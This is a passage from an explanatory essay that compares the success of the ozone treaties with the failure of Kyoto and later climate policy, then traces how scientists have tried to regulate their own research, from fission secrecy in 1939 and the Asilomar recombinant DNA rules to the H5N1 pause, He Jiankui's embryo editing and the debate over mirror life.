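Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-destroying substances, according to the WMO figure in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). In its ozone bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

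The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because it also depends on the weather. The Brazilian article *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for the season, after the air high above the South Pole turned unusually cold. The long-term trend is better established. WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, said that month that the ozone layer had been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully "within several decades", according to TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* (2026).

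### The Senate's vote and the Kyoto Protocol

In 1992 more than 180 countries, including the United States, signed a convention on climate change that set no binding limits on emissions. Three years later they agreed to negotiate limits for rich countries. Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, responded with the resolution that the Senate passed 95–0 in July 1997.

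The Byrd-Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without requiring new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The senators warned that the proposals under discussion could cause "significant job loss, trade disadvantages, increased energy and consumer costs". They also argued that a treaty could do little for the environment if it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. But the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988, even though that treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

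That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed that rich countries would cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets. The American target was a 7% cut, which would have been difficult because US emissions were rising. By 2004 they were 15.8% above the 1990 level. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its economic collapse had already reduced its emissions to 70% of that.

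President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed it because it exempted 80% of the world and "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as evidence that senators opposed Kyoto, although they had voted five months before the treaty existed. They probably did oppose it, since no senator publicly supported ratification.

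These are clearer records of an economic motive than anything in the Chernobyl papers. It is less clear that Kyoto was a workable remedy.

### What the treaties would have cost Americans

Sunstein compares what analysts at the time expected each treaty to do for the United States. The ozone figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and the climate figures in billions of 1990 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
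|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| US meets Montreal's terms alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US meets Kyoto's terms alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The EPA's ozone estimates imply that the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent if it cut CFCs on its own, and $170 if other countries joined in. For Kyoto, Sunstein used figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which imply a gain of about 4 cents per dollar. They calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The zero in the last row is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

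The two sets of numbers are less comparable than they look. The EPA counted deaths from skin cancer as far ahead as 2165 and gave future lives relatively heavy weight. Sunstein's rough estimates of the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the whole world up to 2060 add up to about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. A world total should include the benefits to the United States, so the results evidently depend a great deal on how far ahead analysts look and how they value a life.

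Estimates of what Kyoto would cost varied widely too. Nordhaus and Boyer's ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion with no effective trading. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study, whose figures Sunstein calls "wildly inflated", put the cost at $2,700 per household.

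Sunstein's comparison also judges Kyoto on its own, not as a first step. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was only a partial measure, and governments strengthened it within three years. Kyoto's benefits could have been far larger if it had led to a treaty that covered China and India, but Sunstein deliberately sets that possibility aside. He does support a broader agreement, and Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) quotes him saying the benefits of a sensible one "would greatly outweigh the costs". The lawyer Daniel Magraw objects in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that Sunstein plays down important differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis.

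Sunstein's explanation could still be right despite these objections, because it requires only that politicians believed Kyoto was a bad bargain, whether or not it was. His evidence about what policymakers believed is better for ozone, where the economists' study influenced a dispute among officials. For Kyoto, he concedes that most senators did not calculate costs and benefits and had only a general sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little.

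### Leaving the cost to others

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared protection while leaving others to provide it. Countries can free-ride on climate policy because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so each country benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none.

Suppose that cutting emissions by one tonne costs a country $50 and avoids $190 of harm worldwide, and that 15% of this harm would have fallen on the country itself. Its own benefit is

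0.15 × $190 = $28.50.

If it acts alone, it loses $21.50, although the world as a whole gains $140. Acting alone would benefit it only if it suffered more than about 26% of the harm (50 ÷ 190).

Now suppose there are six such countries, and a seventh that suffers the remaining 10% of the harm. If all seven cut a tonne, each of the six gains

7 × $28.50 − $50 = $149.50.

But a country that drops out while the other six carry on still gains 6 × $28.50 = $171. This is more than it would gain by staying in, because it saves $50 and loses only $28.50. The seventh country also does better by dropping out. If they all reason this way, nobody cuts anything, and they are all worse off than if they had cooperated.

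A treaty can help by making each country's cuts depend on the others'. In this example, one of the six breaks even if each tonne it cuts leads to about 0.75 tonnes of cuts elsewhere (50 ÷ 28.50 − 1).

Free-riding was much less of an obstacle to limiting CFCs than to limiting carbon dioxide, because the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. In the long run, it still needed other countries to make cuts too. The EPA projected that without controls, half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. American cuts alone would have reduced the loss only to 49%, while the treaty would reduce it to 1.2%.

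Free-riding only partly explains the American rejection of Kyoto. A free-rider wants everyone else to keep the agreement, but on Sunstein's figures the United States had little to gain from Kyoto even if everyone else complied. The senators' demand for commitments from developing countries does fit the free-riding explanation, since the senators objected to paying for cuts while competitors paid nothing.

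### Other explanations

Sunstein's account is hard to separate from the availability of cheap substitutes, which were one reason the ozone treaty cost so little. In 1997 the world had no equally cheap replacement for fossil fuels, which supplied most of its energy. But CFC substitutes were partly a result of regulation. American producers began looking for them when they faced public concern and legal restrictions, and a treaty promised an international market for the substitutes. Stronger climate policy in the 1990s might likewise have made clean energy cheap sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

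Regulation was also easier because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. Oil and coal companies could not be confident of selling solar panels. But having few producers did not always make regulation easier, since the influence of ICI, a British producer, helped keep Britain opposed to controls for about a decade. The small number of producers probably does more to explain how quickly the industry's resistance collapsed than why governments acted.

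The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, which made it harder for them to profit by exporting CFCs. Kyoto had no trade sanctions. The economist Scott Barrett gives enforcement more weight than Sunstein does, and sanctions probably help explain why almost every country joined and complied with the ozone treaty. But they can't explain why the United States restricted CFCs in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Countries also had to want the treaty to work before they would agree to include sanctions.

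Another common explanation, that people could see the harm, is only partly right. Satellite images showed a hole as large as the United States, and skin cancer is easy to imagine. The hole did change the negotiations, but the United States had banned sprays seven years before anyone reported it, and European governments still wanted only a freeze two years after the report.

The speed of the harm is the weakest explanation. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, and many of the deaths it projected would have come in the twenty-second century. The IPCC's 1990 forecast was for warming fast enough that many people then alive would notice it. However, American officials warned in 1985 that ozone levels might collapse suddenly, which added urgency.

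Some countries caring more about the environment can't explain the difference either. Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. Expected costs and benefits fit both reversals best, though Sunstein himself cautions against drawing general conclusions from only two cases.

### Paris and the American retreat

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. Developing countries made pledges too, which dealt with part of the Senate's objection. But countries face no penalty for missing their targets, so the agreement does little to stop free-riding.

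President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easier for a later president to leave. The United States withdrew in November 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and withdrew again in January 2026. Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report Despite Progress World Still Far Behind Climate Targets* reports that the latest withdrawal was expected to cancel 0.1°C of the projected improvement in warming.

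At home, the Trump administration has removed the basis for most federal climate rules. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it used this "endangerment finding" to justify limits on emissions from vehicles and power stations. It repealed the finding in February 2026. The first legal challenge reached the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, according to Francis Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until a Democratic president can reverse the repeal.

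The case has moved slowly. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), also written by a supporter of the repeal. On 5 October the judges refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal while the case continues (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). They have not yet ruled on whether the repeal was lawful.

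The EPA has also repealed limits on greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power stations. On 1 October a coalition of mostly Democratic states and cities asked the same court to overturn the repeal, according to *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (Setty, 2026).

### Has climate policy achieved anything?

The contrast with ozone can make climate policy look like a complete failure, which it is not. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world will warm this century. The table combines figures from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026):

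| UNEP report | Warming on current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

About a third of the improvement in 2025 came from a change in UNEP's method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The outlook for pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had revised past emissions upwards, report co-author Anne Olhoff explains in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. If countries also meet their longer-term net-zero promises, UNEP expects about 2.1°C of warming.

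According to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). These figures do not separate the effect of policy from that of cheaper technology, but the two are connected because government subsidies created much of the early demand for solar panels.

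So policy has probably reduced future warming, but it has not yet brought emissions down. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming within 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, and emissions fall 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate adds roughly 0.1°C to the peak.

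## Have scientists managed to regulate their own research?

Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger but could not stop the launch. Scientists have more control, because they can refuse to do an experiment they consider too dangerous. But a rival may then do it and take the credit, so self-regulation in science has usually meant arranging a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work. Physicists tried to halt publication in 1939, molecular biologists halted some experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers did the same in 2012.

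### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and he feared what people would do with it. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He had also patented the idea, and they suspected he wanted money.

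The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger more real. A chain reaction would need each splitting nucleus to release more than one neutron, and several laboratories could test whether it did. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work. He warned that bombs might be possible, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission too, but did not mention secrecy. The French therefore knew they had a competitor and had no reason to expect him to withhold his results. No cable came, and in March the French team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

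Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing in New York. Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority. A few days after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

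At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington said it would cooperate.

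Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact to withhold publication. According to Weart, he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. If his team stayed silent and others published, it could lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. An American news agency had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already made his discovery. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a single letter already in print, which makes his decision seem more accidental than it was.

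Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to give in, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones. But this would work only if the French wanted American data more than they wanted to publish first. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the papers went to print after about a month of restraint.

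On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was feasible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they most needed to build a reputation. The government committee responsible did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that scientists censor themselves.

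In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists described the first step towards making plutonium. The physicists had not seen the connection with bombs, but scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks a committee of physicists controlled everything Americans published on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

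Szilard's plan had needed the consent of every laboratory, but Breit's needed only a few editors to agree. The war also helped. France was collapsing, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier.

The results that physicists withheld included Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as the moderator in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep it quiet, but Pegram persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is uncertain, because the historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and judged it too expensive.

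The voluntary system never really ended, because the army's compulsory secrecy absorbed it. The voluntary system restricted publication but not research, and many of the people who ran it later helped build the bomb. The pressure on them came from war, and commercial profit played little part apart from French hopes for nuclear power.

### Why the scientists' objections of 1945 failed

In 1939 Szilard had also drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the US government to start work on a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). During the war he was chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the bomb project. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many scientists had joined the project.

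On 11 June a committee of seven at the laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They opposed a surprise attack on a Japanese city and wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They argued mainly on strategic grounds. Foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, so the American monopoly would last a few years at most, and then an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control.

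A panel of scientists advising Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The panel included Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Scientists disagreed about the bomb, and the ones with access to Stimson favoured using it. Opinion in Chicago was also divided. In a July poll of 150 staff there, 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

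Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, and 70 scientists signed the final version of 17 July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

It probably would not have changed his mind. By then the army had the weapons and the knowledge to make more, so the scientists had nothing left to withhold. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Few others left, and his departure did not slow the work.

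### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*. One of her teachers, Robert Pollack, feared that an escaped strain could spread cancer, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that Mertz was less naive than most accounts suggest, since she had already studied the ethical dangers of genetic engineering and weighed them against its benefits.

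Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Other laboratories began asking Cohen for his plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these laboratories were planning the kind of experiment Berg had given up.

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main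 US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested against the halt, but no violation came to light. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", though nobody could have checked every laboratory. Compliance was fairly easy because few laboratories had mastered the technique, most other experiments remained open to them, and the halt was due to be reviewed within months. Cohen also sent his plasmid only to people who agreed not to use it for the riskier work.

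### What scientists agreed at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including company representatives and 16 journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). They disagreed about whether the experiments posed any danger. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted the experiments to proceed, and heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks.

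By the end they had agreed to replace the halt with rules. The organisers set these out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). The principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that scientists should revise both as they learned more. There were four grades:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
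|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals or animal viruses | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
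| High | Work that could create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They also agreed to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those with toxin genes, and those using more than 10 litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

The weakened bacteria were the main new idea. Instead of relying only on walls and filters, biologists would breed strains that could barely survive outside the laboratory. NIH later required that no more than about one in 100 million should pass on the recombinant DNA after an escape. A litre of dense culture holds roughly 10¹² bacteria, so if someone spilled all of it,

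10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10,000

might still do so. This helps explain why the rules kept the physical barriers and limited the volume as well.

### What they left out

*CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) points out that the organisers explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. They also did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, such as the genetically modified crops that farmers later planted.

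*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) notes that the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret biological weapons programme, despite a recent treaty banning such weapons, and that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The treaty had made the question of weapons seem settled.

Commerce was barely discussed either. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the halt. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the patent application had become public then, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it enforce safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence that it did so during the later races to clone genes.

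### From professional rules to public ones

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound only institutions that received federal money for the research, and companies could ignore them. But the government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so scientists who broke the rules could lose their livelihoods. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH, penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

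That same day in June, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised hearing on whether Harvard should build a laboratory for moderate-risk work, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council then halted the riskier experiments in the city and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In February 1977 the council accepted the board's advice to allow the work under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards.

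The halt in Cambridge lasted about seven months, as long as the scientists' own. It is good evidence against the fear that ordinary people would ban what they didn't understand. The local rules did not drive companies away. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) studied how biotechnology firms settled in the Boston area, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports his conclusion that companies chose to adapt to the regulations, which gave them certainty about what they could do.

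Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the whole process had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

### Why the rules were relaxed

From 1979 NIH relaxed its guidelines quickly, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. It did so partly because no recombinant organism had made anybody ill, and scientists had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to spread in people. When they exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, hardly any of the mice were infected.

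This evidence might have come sooner, but the rules allowed the polyoma test only in a laboratory with the strictest containment. In his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, adds in the foreword that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so every proposal to loosen them looked like a breach.

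Commercial competition was another reason. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. A Harvard group had to travel to a British military laboratory in 1978 because it was barred from using human DNA without the strictest containment. Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, and succeeded first. The rules therefore influenced who won, which gave academic scientists a strong reason to want them loosened.

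The historian Susan Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, puts most weight on these interests. She argues that scientists studied the narrow question of whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic, then treated the reassuring answer as if it covered the hazards in general. Her criticism of how they argued in the late 1970s is fair. But laboratories around the world have used the technique for half a century without the disasters people feared, so the decision to relax the rules looks right even if the motives were mixed.

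### A model, or a way to keep outsiders out?

Walters regards Asilomar as a prudent response to what scientists knew in 1975, and thinks it and the NIH rules delayed research by at most two or three years. The scientists also raised the alarm before anyone had been harmed, unlike the Chernobyl designers and the oil companies.

Wright judges the Asilomar conference more harshly. In an email printed in *spineless again*, the newsletter of the campaign group Biosafety Now, she calls it "an inherently political event" and says it was designed to support an earlier decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls. The dates partly support her account, since Berg's group had asked NIH for an advisory committee in July 1974, seven months before the conference. Botelho (2019) notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular and looks instead to Science for the People, a radical group whose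 members took part in the Cambridge dispute. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation, not its particular rules.

Both verdicts seem to me too simple to choose between; on laboratory safety, the scientists did well.

The scientists did much worse on the question of who should decide, and events in Cambridge showed that they had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. But the narrow agenda also allowed 150 people to agree within days. Asilomar's name still carries enough prestige that AI researchers met there in 2017 to draw up their own principles.

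### Influenza and the limits of a voluntary pause

Accidents with dangerous viruses happen. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox. Her darkroom was a floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. According to the Hoover Institution, the laboratory was rushing to finish its research before it had to close, even though international inspectors had warned that its working conditions were unsafe.

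In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The two scientists wanted to learn which mutations would let it spread between people. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work. In December a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the key details.

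On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted until January 2013, and longer for work that depended on American money, because the US government had not finished its rules. The researchers stopped making new viruses during the pause, but it did not prevent publication of the results that had caused the alarm. The advisory board reversed its position on revised versions of the papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full before the pause ended.

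On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and asked scientists already doing them to pause. It acted after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. NIH later exempted some projects. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a review of each proposal. Under the new system, officials allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's lines of research to resume. Critics objected that officials did not publish their reasons.

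President Trump ordered a stricter approach on 5 May 2025. His executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could endanger the public, until a new policy was ready. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order also asked officials to propose controls on research that receives no federal money, which NIH's 1976 guidelines did not cover. Those controls would probably need a new law.

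### The scientist who went ahead

CRISPR, a cheap and precise technique for editing genes, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, proposed a worldwide moratorium on such changes. That December an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

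In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was weak, because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of a father with HIV. Chinese investigators said that He had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

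Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. The professional consensus also had loopholes. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies had said that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, and He claimed to have followed its advice.

After the scandal, some prominent scientists called for a formal moratorium, while scientific academies set up an international commission to describe how editing might one day proceed. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, called the commission premature and objected to letting one body set the agenda for the world. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The US Congress had already barred the regulator from considering applications for trials. Even so, the American start-up Preventive announced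 in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely, so commercial interest is growing before scientists have agreed that embryos should be edited.

### Stopping before anyone can start

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

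In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells. They thought doing so would take at least a decade, so they were asking colleagues to give up a distant goal.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They disagreed mainly about which research to restrict. A ban on complete mirror cells would have few drawbacks at present, but some also want to restrict steps towards one, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells. Chemists want mirror ribosomes to make drugs. The risk is also hard to test, since the most direct experiment would be to build the organism.

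Mirror life was one of the main topics when 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists others, including biological weapons and artificial intelligence. The organisers invited many groups missing from the 1975 meeting, including social scientists, Chinese researchers and members of Indigenous communities. With so many subjects, participants could not adopt a single conclusion. Instead, they published 27 statements, each needing support from only about 30 people. According to Cobb, they hardly discussed embryo editing or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had wanted a debate on the latter.

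### When restraint held

The length of each halt depended partly on what people stood to lose by breaking it:

| Halt | Actual length | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | About a month | None |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Until the government took over | Editors would not print the paper |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Loss of reputation |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 12 months | Loss of reputation |
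| US funding for risky virus research, 2014 | 38 months | Loss of federal money |

Restraint was easiest when few laboratories could do the work. If each laboratory independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 60% with 10 laboratories (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.6% with 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). Real laboratories' choices are not independent, because they watch each other, and this can make restraint more or less likely. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results partly because he expected others to publish, while the flu researchers knew each other and announced their pause together.

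A single main funder helped because it could punish scientists who would otherwise have ignored their colleagues. NIH had this power over Cline, but He Jiankui had found money elsewhere. Breit's committee did not need a funder's help because almost every important American physics paper went through a few journals.

Low commercial stakes also helped. Biologists accepted the 1974 halt two years before Genentech was founded, and by 1977 the race to produce insulin was already straining the rules. The chance to be first also tempted scientists, including the French physicists and He Jiankui.

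Finally, most of the voluntary halts were short, or at least began that way. In 1974 scientists gave up a few experiments for some months, and the evidence then turned out reassuring. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a permanent ban if the evidence had been alarming. Mirror life may show whether scientists will accept a longer halt. Few laboratories could attempt to make it and nobody is selling it, but its opponents want a halt with no end date, and no single funder could enforce one.

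## When does an organisation gain by putting safety off?

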